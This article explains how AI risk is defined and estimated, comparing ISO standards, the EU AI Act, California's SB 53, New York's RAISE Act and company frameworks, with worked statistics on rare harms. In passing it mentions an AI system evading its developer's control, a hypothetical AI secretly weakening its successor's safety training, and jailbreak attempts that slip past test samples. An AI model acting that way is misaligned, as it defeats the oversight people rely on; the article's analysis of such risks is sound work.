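# Measuring AI risk: common definitions and methods of estimation

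## What does it mean to estimate a risk?

Assessing the risk of an AI system means trying to identify what harm it could do and estimate how likely and how severe that harm would be. AI companies, regulators and academic researchers all do this, using methods borrowed mostly from older fields such as nuclear engineering, aviation and product safety. They do not all measure the same thing, so two assessments of the same system can reach conclusions that seem to conflict.

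For example, Anthropic ran trials in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had only the internet, while the others also had Anthropic's language model Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that participants with access to the Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical mistakes. Anthropic decided it could no longer confidently rule out that Opus 4 would help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons, so it released the model in 2025 under stricter protections as a precaution.

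*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices in a real laboratory instead. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Seventy-seven could use leading models from three companies, including Opus 4, and 76 had only the internet. Four people in the first group (5.2%) and five in the second (6.6%) finished the core tasks. The researchers concluded that mid-2025 models did not substantially raise novices' success at complex laboratory work. However, so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, and participants with AI tended to get further through the intermediate steps, so AI may still have helped.

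Both teams measured uplift, which is how much AI assistance increases a person's ability to cause harm. Anthropic measured it in written plans, and Hong and colleagues in laboratory work. Neither estimated how many people would attempt an attack, how many would succeed or how many victims there would be. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) addresses that question for the tests behind the Opus 4 decision. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that its staff debate whether they can meaningfully estimate the size of the risk.

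### From hazard to harm

A household climbs a ladder 50 times a year to change bulbs and reach high shelves. (All figures in this example are invented.) The *hazard*, the possible source of harm, is the height. The *event* is a fall. The *harm* is the injury, and its *severity* is how bad the injury is in a stated unit. Here the unit is days of lost work, with one day for a bruise and 100 for a broken leg. *Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC Guide 51, 2014), a guide for people who write product standards, defines harm as injury to people's health or damage to property or the environment. Writers on AI often add damage to rights and institutions.

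*Exposure* is the amount of use over which someone counts the harms. If one climb in 1,000 ends in a fall, a person who climbs a ladder 50 times a year has a 0.1% chance of falling per climb and a just under 5% chance per year. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the chance that a given interaction with AI causes harm is usually low, but the chance that some interaction does so during a year is much higher, because it accumulates over users and time. An assistant that did harm once in ten million conversations would do it ten times a day on average if people held 100 million conversations a day.

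Suppose nine in ten falls cause a bruise and one in ten causes a broken leg. The average fall then leads to 10.9 lost days of work. Since 50 climbs a year lead to an average of 0.05 falls, the *expected harm* is about 0.55 lost days of work a year.

Whether that is a lot depends on the *baseline*, the risk that would exist without the ladder. If household members would otherwise stand on a chair, they might fall four times as often but break a leg in only one fall out of 50. That comes to about 0.60 days a year, so the ladder makes the household slightly safer. If they would otherwise not replace the bulbs, the ladder adds the full 0.55 days a year. In both biology trials, the baseline was a person with an internet connection.

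Rubber feet that halve the number of falls would leave about 0.27 days a year. This is the *residual risk*, the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) expresses risk as hazard divided by safeguards. The ocean is the same hazard to a rowboat as to a liner, but the liner's passengers run a much smaller risk. Adding safeguards reduces the risk but never brings it to zero.

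### Three accounts of risk

Soon after its founding, the Society for Risk Analysis appointed a committee to define "risk". According to *The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997), the committee gave up after four years and recommended that each author choose a definition and explain it clearly. Three definitions have most influenced work about AI.

Kaplan and Garrick treat a risk as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. Each possible course of events gives one triplet of scenario, probability and damage, and the risk is the complete set of triplets. The set for the ladder is small if we ignore the small chance of two falls in a year.

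| What can happen in a year | Probability | Days of work lost | Probability of losing at least that many days |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fall | 95% | 0 | 100% |
| Fall with a bruise | 4.5% | 1 | 5% |
| Fall with a broken leg | 0.5% | 100 | 0.5% |

The last column, plotted against the days lost, gives what engineers call a risk curve. Kaplan and Garrick insist that the risk is the curve, not its average. They find the common formula "probability times consequence" misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. For example, a machine that kills one person every year and a machine with a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing a million people have the same expected harm, yet few people would regulate them alike. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for the continual monitoring of AI systems, still defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm. A single number makes it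 easy to rank systems, and Kaplan and Garrick accept that one can compute it, though with "a great loss of information".

Kaplan and Garrick formally define a hazard as a list of scenarios and their damages, without the probabilities that a risk would include. This definition is useful for interpreting tests of an AI model's capabilities. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) describes such capabilities as sources of risk and the test scores as inputs to a risk model, whose output would be in units of harm and likelihood.

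Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, the American assessment of nuclear accidents published in 1975, objected that nobody can list everything that might go wrong. Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding one more row, "other", and estimating its probability from the fact that nothing of the kind has happened in all the years of operation so far. This works tolerably well for reactors of an established design, but a technology that changes every few months has a much shorter record to reason from.

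Guide 51, from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines risk as a combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. The European Union's AI Act uses almost identical wording. The guide's definition doesn't require a list of scenarios or specify how to combine probability and severity. The guide does break the probability down into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. For the ladder, these are how often someone climbs, how often a foot slips, and whether there is a shelf to grab. The guide also tells standards writers to consider easily foreseeable misuse, such as standing on the top rung.

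ISO's *Risk management* (2018), better known as ISO 31000, is meant for organisations of all kinds and has the broadest of the three definitions. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect can be good or bad. If the household wants the bulbs changed by Saturday, a power cut is a risk, and so is the chance of finishing on Thursday. Under Guide 51 neither would count, since neither harms people, property or the environment. Kaplan and Garrick's definition always involves some loss or damage, so it could include the power cut but not the early finish. ISO 31000 also lets likelihood be expressed in either words or numbers.

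ISO 31000's broad definition measures risk against the organisation's own objectives, so harm to a stranger counts if the organisation has made avoiding such harm an objective, or if the harm leads to a lawsuit against it. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) contrasts this with the AI Act, which focuses on people's health, safety and fundamental rights. For example, a household that pays a handyman to climb has dealt with its own risk, but the handyman can still fall. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, therefore take their sequence of steps from ISO 31000 but their content mainly from Guide 51, and they do not count transferring a risk to someone else as mitigation. Touzet and colleagues also prefer Guide 51, arguing that the risks of advanced AI reach well beyond the developer. Guide 51 seems the right choice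 for assessing a developer's effect on the public. The comment period on a draft third edition of ISO's *Risk management* closed in March 2026, so ISO 31000 may still change.

### Chance and ignorance

All three accounts rely on some notion of likelihood, but it may not always be possible to assign one. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" only for cases where people can measure the odds and called the rest "uncertainty". A champagne maker knows roughly what share of the bottles will burst and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. Someone founding a new kind of business has no sufficiently similar cases to count. By Knight's standard, much of what people call AI risk is uncertainty.

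Kaplan and Garrick instead distinguish risk from uncertainty by the possibility of loss, so an heir who will receive either one or two million dollars faces uncertainty but no risk. They also argue that missing data does not rule out a probability, and that when data are scarce, probability is the only tool left. They use *frequency* for the result of repeated trials and *probability* for a degree of confidence, which one can hold about an event that will happen only once. To give probability a fixed meaning, they imagine a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. Someone who gives a horse a 0.632 probability of winning is as confident that it will win as they are of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower.

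The disagreement is about whether a probability estimate carries any information without a track record to support it. One compromise is to give a range. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) use the example of an evaluator who puts the chance that a model gives inaccurate information between 25% and 50%. The evaluator considers this at least as likely as getting two heads in two coin tosses, but no more likely than getting heads in one. They also recommend stating how strong the knowledge behind the estimate is. A range reflects Knight's point that the odds are not firmly known, but decision-makers can still use it.

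Risk analysts also separate two reasons for not knowing what will happen. One is chance variation. Even if the fall rate is known to be exactly one in 1,000, nobody can say whether this year's climbs will include a fall. The other is *epistemic uncertainty*, a lack of knowledge that more evidence could reduce. For example, the ladder might have a cracked rung that makes the true rate one in 100. If the household thinks there is a 10% chance of that, it should expect 0.095 falls a year, nearly double the earlier figure. A five-minute inspection would change the estimate to either 0.05 or 0.5, but it would not reveal when a fall would happen. Kaplan and Garrick's fuller definition of risk separates the two kinds of uncertainty by using a family of curves, one for each level of confidence about the frequencies.

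Most of the uncertainty about AI risk comes from ignorance. Touzet and colleagues attribute this ignorance to scarce historical data, outsiders' lack of access to the models, and a training process that produces systems whose inner workings even their developers cannot fully explain. The laboratory trial shows that more evidence of the same kind would only partly help. Hong and colleagues' estimate of the effect on completing the core tasks ranged from roughly a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. A larger trial would narrow the range, but even a very large one of the same design would not show how a determined attacker, who must also obtain materials and set up a laboratory, compares with a paid volunteer in Massachusetts.

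### Why the estimate comes before the safeguard

Estimating a risk is one part of risk management, which usually has five stages. Their names vary between standards; Ziosi and colleagues call them planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. In *planning*, the household decides which jobs and climbers to consider and how much risk it will accept, say 0.3 lost days a year. In *identification*, it looks for ways someone could fall. In *analysis*, it estimates the risk at 0.55 days a year. In *evaluation*, it compares this estimate with the limit and finds the risk too high. In *mitigation*, it fits the rubber feet. It then estimates again and can stop, because the new figure of 0.27 is within the limit.

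Evaluating a risk requires an estimate of it, but sources disagree about what makes a risk acceptable. For ISO and IEC, a risk is tolerable if society, given its current values, accepts that level of risk in that context. Kaplan and Garrick hold that no risk is acceptable in isolation. For example, if a cheap pole with a gripper can change bulbs from the floor, even 0.27 days is too much, because the pole gives the same benefit with less risk. If the only alternative is darkness, a higher figure might be acceptable.

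The choice of safeguard also depends on the estimate, which is the basic argument for measuring before mitigating. Feet that halve the number of falls bring a ladder that causes 0.55 lost days a year within the limit of 0.3, but leave a rickety one that causes 5.5 at about nine times the limit. Without the starting figure, nobody can tell how much harm the feet prevent, whether they are enough, or whether spending the money on the stairs would have prevented more injuries. Touzet and colleagues add that an estimate with a number for each step from hazard to harm shows where AI contributes most to the danger, and so where a safeguard should go first.

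They also warn against trusting a figure merely because it looks precise. A model of email fraud that treats every attack as an independent event will underestimate the risk, since attackers learn from failed attempts. An estimate that is too low can make a weak safeguard look sufficient.

Anthropic put protections on Opus 4 without estimating the risk in this sense. Many people would argue that this was justified because some dangers leave no time to measure them first. The protections included automated filters that block a narrow class of dangerous biological information. But Anthropic's account includes no figure for how much they lower the chance of an attack, so a government with a fixed budget could not use it to compare such filters with screening orders for synthetic DNA, which Anthropic also supports.

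## What do laws, companies and researchers mean by "AI risk"?

Unlike the household with the ladder, people who assess AI have not agreed on which harm to count or what unit to count it in. In an invented case, criminal gangs use an advanced language model to find weak points in computer networks and to write ransomware, software that locks an organisation's files until it pays. Over a year they carry out 200 attacks. Twenty people die, mostly because hospitals cannot treat them in time, and the damage comes to $800 million. No single attack kills more than three people or costs more than $50 million, and people choose every target and direct every attack.

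Most of the definitions below describe possible harm, so we test whether each one would cover the risk of a year like this.

### Laws

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines both "risk" and "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 3*, which gives the Act's definitions as of May 2026, treats risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, as Guide 51 does. The definition sets no minimum size of harm, so it covers the ransomware year and would also cover a single death.

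According to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, the Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights such as privacy, non-discrimination and a fair trial, and it refers to democracy, the rule of law and the environment. Neither the Act's original impact assessment nor the Commission's later guidelines explains how to calculate risk to such different things. The Act's rules depend on a system's purpose as well as its potential harm. For example, the Act bans employers from using AI to infer their workers' emotions but allows this for medical or safety reasons, even though the intrusion on the worker is much the same.

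"Systemic risk" applies only to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The risk must be specific to these models' "high-impact capabilities". It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because the models reach many users or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model. The definition contains no figures. In *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP for GPAI*, Karathanasis criticises the wording as unclear and redundant, since "high-impact" describes the source of the risk and "significant impact" describes its effect on the market.

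High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. That standard rises as models improve, so a model that was among the best in 2024 may be ordinary two years later without having become any safer. The year of ransomware attacks probably counts as a systemic risk if the newest models made the attacks possible, because the attacks harmed public health and security in many places. If the gangs could have done the same with a much weaker model, the risk would not be specific to high-impact capabilities.

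California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is much narrower. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the enacted text, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to a very large harm in a single incident. The harm must be the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. In that incident, the model must also do at least one of the following:

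- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The year of ransomware attacks falls outside this definition. Even combined, the 200 attacks cause too few deaths and too little damage to meet it. If each attack were three times as deadly and costly, the total would reach 60 deaths and $2.4 billion, but the worst single attack would still kill only nine people and cost $150 million.

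The role people play matters even more than the size of the harm. Under SB 53, a model's expert help counts only for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, while a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A ransomware attack that killed 500 patients would therefore fall outside the definition if people had directed the model throughout and the model had not evaded anyone's control.

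SB 53 also does not define "single incident", so it is unclear where one incident ends and the next begins. In 2017, attackers spread the NotPetya malware through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and it did an estimated $10 billion of damage to companies around the world. This could be one incident or thousands, depending on whether one counts releases of malware or victims. The law also sets no probability threshold for a "material" risk, so two assessors could agree that an attack would kill 1,000 people and has a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year, but disagree about whether the risk is material.

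SB 53's definition also includes a baseline. It excludes the risk from information that a model provides if people can find much the same information somewhere other than a foundation model, the kind of broadly trained model that the law covers. A developer whose model repeats a published recipe for a poison has therefore not created a catastrophic risk under the law, even if the poison could kill many people.

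New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE) originally referred to "critical harm", with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. An amendment signed on 27 March 2026 replaced this term with California's "catastrophic risk", according to *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a comparison of the two states' laws by the law firm Cooley. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new definition is broader because it lowers the number of victims to just over 50, but narrower because the harm must come from a single incident. For example, four nerve-gas attacks that each seriously injured 30 people would together reach the old threshold but not the new one.

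The New York State Senate's bill amending the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also excludes falls in share value from what counts as damage. This matters for cyberattacks because a listed company may lose far more in market value than it spends on repairs.

### Companies

Companies' own frameworks set a higher threshold than the American laws. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic says it uses the term in its plain meaning and addresses SB 53's definition in separate compliance documents. The policy sets no general minimum number of deaths. It gives a concrete threshold only for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, which count only if they could cause consequences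 comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19, a pandemic that killed millions.

The year of ransomware attacks is far below that level. It also doesn't match any of the dangers for which the policy sets capability thresholds: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. Anthropic addresses other concerns in documents such as its usage policy, so it may still address a harm that this definition leaves out.

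The threshold for sabotage is unusual because it covers sabotage that could lead to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe", even if no disaster follows directly from what the AI does. For example, an AI system that secretly weakened its successor's safety training might hurt nobody that year, but Anthropic would still count the raised odds as the outcome to prevent. SB 53's definition is instead based on the deaths or damage that an incident would cause.

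Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025), harm is "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, the ransomware year reaches 1% of the first threshold and 0.4% of the second.

OpenAI uses further tests to decide which dangers to track most closely. There must be a plausible route to severe harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the relevant capabilities. The harm must be "net new", meaning that people could not have caused it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of about 2021. It must also be felt immediately or be impossible to remedy. A year of small attacks fits this last test poorly because the damage builds up slowly and victims can restore their files,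 although the deaths cannot be remedied.

Even so, the framework could apply to the model the gangs used. Cybersecurity is one of the areas OpenAI tracks, and a model reaches the "High" threshold if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks. OpenAI would then require safeguards before release, and those safeguards might prevent the ransomware year even though it would not count as severe harm.

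OpenAI has a second definition in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, which explains how the company meets its obligations under Californian and EU law. The framework uses "systemic risk" for both the EU's systemic risks and California's catastrophic risks, and includes risks of more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in property losses from a single incident. (SB 53 also counts serious injuries.) The ransomware year is below those figures but might still count, because they are only examples and the framework also covers large-scale cyberattacks in general. In announcing the document, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework, which has a threshold of thousands of deaths rather than about 50, "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

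The *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, sets Critical Capability Levels for "severe" harm and Tracked Capability Levels for "significant" harm. A model reaches the critical level for cyberattacks if it gives attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The thresholds do not define either kind of harm by a number of deaths or dollars.

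Google refers to expected harm, so it could in principle add up many small attacks, as the household added up its falls. The year of ransomware attacks would then count if Google considered 20 deaths and $800 million severe. If Google considered them only significant, the year would not count, because the framework has a lower level for weapons and for AI systems that might escape human control, but not for cyberattacks.

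Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. One reason is that thresholds often rely on words like "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Another is that some definitions give a severity but no probability, and a limit on risk needs both. Under OpenAI's definition, 5,000 deaths would be severe, but the definition doesn't specify whether a one-in-a-million yearly chance of them would be acceptable.

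### Researchers

The definitions that require the most severe harm come from philosophy. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defines an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines it as a risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Both definitions cover any cause, including asteroids, engineered pandemics and AI.

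Neither definition sets a minimum number of deaths. A war that killed half of humanity would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors eventually rebuilt. A permanent worldwide dictatorship could be one even if nobody died when it was established. The ransomware year does not meet either definition. Surveys that ask experts about existential risk often use other wordings, and some refer only to extinction.

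At the other extreme is the AI Risk Repository, a database from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Peter Slattery and colleagues introduced it in *The AI Risk Repository* (2024), after collecting 777 descriptions of risks from 43 existing classifications. Their definition covers any unfortunate occurrence that might result from developing or deploying AI. They sorted the entries by whether a human or an AI causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. They also sorted them into seven domains:

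- discrimination and toxic content;
- privacy and security;
- misinformation;
- malicious use;
- human-computer interaction, which includes overreliance on AI;
- social, economic and environmental harm;
- failures and limitations of AI systems.

The ransomware year belongs under malicious use, which has a subdomain for cyberattacks. Later versions of the repository contain many more entries.

The repository is useful for checking whether an assessment has overlooked a risk, because none of the 43 classifications covered all 23 of the subdomains that Slattery and colleagues identified. The number of entries in a domain shows how often authors have written about it, but doesn't measure how much harm it does.

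### The definitions side by side

The table compares the definitions and gives the result for the ransomware year.

| Definition | Kind of harm | Minimum size and unit | Single event or total | Role of the AI | Time span | What people assess | Ransomware year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, "risk" | Health, safety, rights, democracy, environment | None | Either | An AI system causes or contributes to harm | None given | A system and its purpose | Counts |
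| AI Act, "systemic risk" | Public health, safety, security, rights, society | "Significant" effect on the EU market | Either, if it can spread at scale | Specific to the most advanced capabilities | None given | A general-purpose model | Probably counts |
| SB 53 and amended RAISE, "catastrophic risk" | Death, serious injury, property loss | Over 50 people or $1 billion | Single incident | Material contribution through listed conduct | None given | A developer's frontier models | Does not count |
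| Anthropic, "catastrophic risk" | Existential threats, global destabilisation | No general figure; COVID-19 for new weapons | Not specified | Help with weapons, sabotage or faster research | None given | The company's models, with advice for the industry | Does not count |
| OpenAI, "severe harm" | Death, grave injury, economic damage | Thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars | Not specified | Makes possible something new since about 2021 | None given | A model's capabilities | Does not count |
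| OpenAI, "systemic risk" | Cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation, loss of control | Includes over 50 deaths or $1 billion | Single incident for those figures | Material contribution for those figures | None given | Models that the laws cover | Unclear |
| Google, "severe" harm | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control | No figure in the thresholds | Not specified | Adds to a baseline without generative AI | None given | A model's capabilities | Unclear |
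| Bostrom and Ord, "existential risk" | Extinction or lasting loss of potential | Humanity's whole future | Either | Any cause, including AI | Permanent effect | The world | Does not count |
| MIT repository | Any | None | Either | Any, by a human or an AI | Before or after deployment | Published descriptions of risks | Counts |

None of the definitions in law or company policy states the period over which to count harm. The period matters little when listing dangers, but it greatly affects a probability, as in the ladder example.

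The result can also depend on whether an assessor looks at one model or the whole industry. If ten companies each release a model that adds two deaths a year from ransomware, an assessor would count two deaths a year for each model but 20 for the industry. Anthropic accepts that the total across all developers is what matters to society, but says no single company can control it.

### Why the definitions differ

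The definitions differ partly because they serve different purposes. A company that breaks SB 53 can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so it needs to know which harms the law covers. A figure such as 50 people is a clearer threshold than "severe". California's legislature said it wanted to track the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies, which explains why SB 53 covers only models trained with a very large amount of computing power. The EU passed the AI Act largely under its power to regulate its internal market, which helps explain why a definition about public health and safety also refers to the market.

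Lawmakers may also accept a definition more readily when it has smaller legal consequences. Cooley notes that the original RAISE Act banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act has no such ban, and its definition mainly determines what developers must publish and report.

A company's own framework has a different purpose, to direct its staff's attention. OpenAI explains that it set a high bar so that the most severe risks receive attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many smaller harms. This is a reasonable way to organise a company, and it misleads only if a reader takes "little risk of severe harm" to mean little risk of any kind.

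The people who define AI risk also have an interest in the result. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* warns of "risk hacking", in which companies choose a method that puts their systems in a lower risk category with fewer obligations. The danger is greatest where the same company picks and applies the method. Regulators may have the opposite incentive, since classifying a system as high-risk lets them examine it more closely.

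But the parties would disagree even if all of them were disinterested. Baruch Fischhoff, Stephen Watson and Chris Hope argued in *Defining Risk* (1984) that defining risk is a political act. A definition reflects how much the people who wrote it think different bad consequences matter, and it can properly change with the decision and the person making it. To make those values explicit, they proposed that analysts list the kinds of consequence, score each technology on each kind, and give each kind a weight. When they tried this on six competing energy technologies, taking account of deaths, illness and public concern, their order from most to least risky depended on the definition.

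Which of two technologies is riskier can depend on how much weight each death gets, as an example with invented figures shows. For the same amount of electricity, one power source kills ten workers and one member of the public, while another kills two workers and four members of the public. The first is riskier if every death counts equally (11 deaths to six), but the second is riskier if only deaths among the public count (four to one). The second becomes riskier once a public death counts for more than about 2.7 times as much as a worker's. More data on accidents would make the counts more accurate, but would not show what the weight should be. Some people think a public death should count for more because workers accept the danger and are paid for it. Others reply that many workers have little choice.

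The same problem arises in deciding whether to count diffuse harms such as discrimination alongside disasters. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* observes that most American state laws on AI concern bias, discrimination or the deception of consumers, whereas RAISE concerns catastrophes. Suppose a hiring program marks down applicants from one ethnic group, and 100,000 people each lose $8,000 in pay over a year. The total loss is $800 million, the same as the damage from the ransomware. The AI Act treats most recruitment software as high-risk, and the MIT repository lists discrimination as a domain. Under SB 53, however, the hiring program poses no catastrophic risk, because it injures nobody and does nothing on the law's list. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also set no thresholds for discrimination.

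There are good reasons to keep such harms separate. Courts can compensate people for lost pay, and regulators can correct a biased program after they discover it, but nobody can reverse a pandemic. The harms also require different experts, since someone who can audit hiring decisions may know nothing about viruses. Other laws already forbid discrimination in hiring, but few existing laws deal with an AI system that escapes its developer's control. Bostrom and Ord consider extinction uniquely bad because it would also prevent all future generations from existing.

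The main argument for counting diffuse harms is that they can add up to more than the disasters. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of an AI-assisted attack that kills 1,000 people. The expected harm is ten deaths a year, half as many as in the ransomware year, yet SB 53 could cover the attack and not the ransomware. Kaplan and Garrick would object to comparing averages, and many people would pay more to prevent the rare disaster than the steady loss. That is a reason to give large events extra weight, but not to leave small ones out of every assessment.

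In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that an existential catastrophe could come from one decisive event or from smaller disruptions that gradually accumulate and weaken institutions until a shock brings them down. If she is right, a definition that looks only at single incidents could miss an important route to the outcome that worries Bostrom and Ord. Her argument is hard to test because nobody has a reliable way to estimate how much a given amount of fraud or misinformation weakens a society.

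Assessors can make their results useful to people with other values without settling these questions. For the ransomware year, they could report the number of deaths, the damage in dollars, the size of the largest attack and how much the people involved relied on the model. A Californian regulator could then check the largest attack against SB 53, and a hospital network could use the yearly total. Neither could do this if the assessors reported only that the model poses "low catastrophic risk".

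## Why does a shared definition still give different numbers?

Two assessors can use the same legal definition of risk to study the same AI system and still report very different figures. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be, but it leaves open which event the probability refers to, how to measure severity and how to combine the two. Gustavo Gil Gasiola, Sarah Cen and Frederike Zufall examine each of these gaps in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, published in August 2026. Assessors must also choose a baseline, which isn't in the definition.

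### The probability of what?

Gil Gasiola and colleagues compare the problem to a weather forecast. A "40% chance of rain" could mean that it rained on 40% of similar days in the past. It could also mean that it will rain for about 40% of the day, in which case some rain is almost certain.

Suppose an AI assistant causes one serious harm per 100 million conversations, and people hold a billion conversations with it each week. (The figures in this section's examples are invented unless a source is named.) All of the following are then true:

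| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| A given conversation causes serious harm | 1 in 100 million |
| Someone who has five conversations a week suffers serious harm within a year | About 1 in 385,000 |
| At least one conversation causes serious harm within a week | Over 99.99% |

The chance per conversation is negligible, yet the assistant causes an average of ten serious harms a week, or 520 a year. The provider may prefer to publish the first row, but someone deciding whether to use the assistant needs the second, and a regulator responsible for the whole population needs the expected number of harms.

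Minor harms can disappear in the same way. Gil Gasiola and colleagues give the example of social media posts. One post may affect a user's mental health too little to matter, but a user may see thousands of them.

European product inspectors face the same problem. The European Commission's *Guidelines for the management of the European Union Rapid Information System 'RAPEX'* describe an electrical appliance with a defect that could start a fire. The risk level may be only "low" if a single appliance has less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a fatal fire during its lifetime. But the Commission adds that fatal fires are almost inevitable if millions of the appliances are on the market. If five million appliances each had a 0.8-in-a-million chance, they would cause four fatal fires on average, with a 98% chance of at least one.

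The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/3173* (2024), which continues this system, asks national authorities to report a product's risk level and, if they know it, the number of items affected. AI providers could similarly publish the rate of harm per conversation and the number of conversations, so that readers could work out the other figures. Both numbers would have to describe a particular service, because a model's risk can change with the conditions in which people use it, as *CENTRY* points out.

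### When tests find no harm

In practice nobody knows the true rate. Suppose evaluators run 10,000 test conversations with the same assistant and none causes serious harm. They could estimate the rate in at least three ways.

The simplest is the observed frequency, which is zero harms divided by 10,000 tests, or zero.

Laplace's rule adds one imaginary harmful test and one imaginary harmless test to the results, which gives an estimate of 1 in 10,002. The rule follows from assuming, before any testing, that every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely.

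The third method gives an upper bound. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that all 10,000 tests are harmless is (1 − *p*)^10,000. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 in 10,000. At higher rates, the chance of a clean result is less than 5%, so statisticians call 3 in 10,000 the 95% upper bound. The shortcut of dividing three by the number of clean tests is called the rule of three.

| Method | Estimated rate | Harms in a billion conversations |
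|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency | 0 | 0 |
| Laplace's rule | About 1 in 10,000 | About 100,000 |
| 95% upper bound | About 3 in 10,000 | About 300,000 |

The true number in this example is ten. The observed frequency gives an estimate that is too low, and Laplace's rule gives one that is 10,000 times too high. The upper bound is correct, since ten is less than 300,000, but it's too loose to help anyone decide what to do.

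The tests are too few to measure such a rare event. At a true rate of 1 in 100 million, 10,000 tests would find no harm 99.99% of the time. Evaluators would need about 300 million tests with no harm to bring the upper bound down to the true rate, as many conversations as users hold in two days. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a study of how to certify the risk of AI agents, cites work from 1993 that made the same point about testing for very rare failures.

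Laplace's figure also depends heavily on its starting assumption. Another standard assumption, which gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%, halves the estimate to about 50,000 harms a week using the same evidence.

Gil Gasiola and colleagues warn that using the observed frequency gives providers a reason to collect little data, because a provider that has seen no harm can report a risk of zero. With the upper bound, a provider that wants a lower figure has to run more tests, because the bound is about 3% after 100 tests without harm and 0.03% after 10,000. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a similar example from medicine, a 1995 recommendation that doctors report upper bounds for complications that have not yet occurred.

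Rare failures can also be estimated without waiting for them to happen. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that splits a rare event into a series of more likely stages and multiplies their probabilities. For example, if an event has four stages, and each has a 1 in 100 chance once the previous one has happened, the event has a 1 in 100 million chance. Evaluators can estimate the probability of each stage with a few thousand samples, but the result applies only to the kind of input they sampled.

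### Why tests may differ from real use

All these calculations assume that test conversations resemble real ones. They may not, for several reasons.

Some users try to get around a model's safeguards, a practice called jailbreaking. Suppose one real conversation in 100,000 is a jailbreak attempt, and one attempt in 100 leads to serious harm. That would add 100 harms a week. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would probably contain no attempts and so miss this source of harm.

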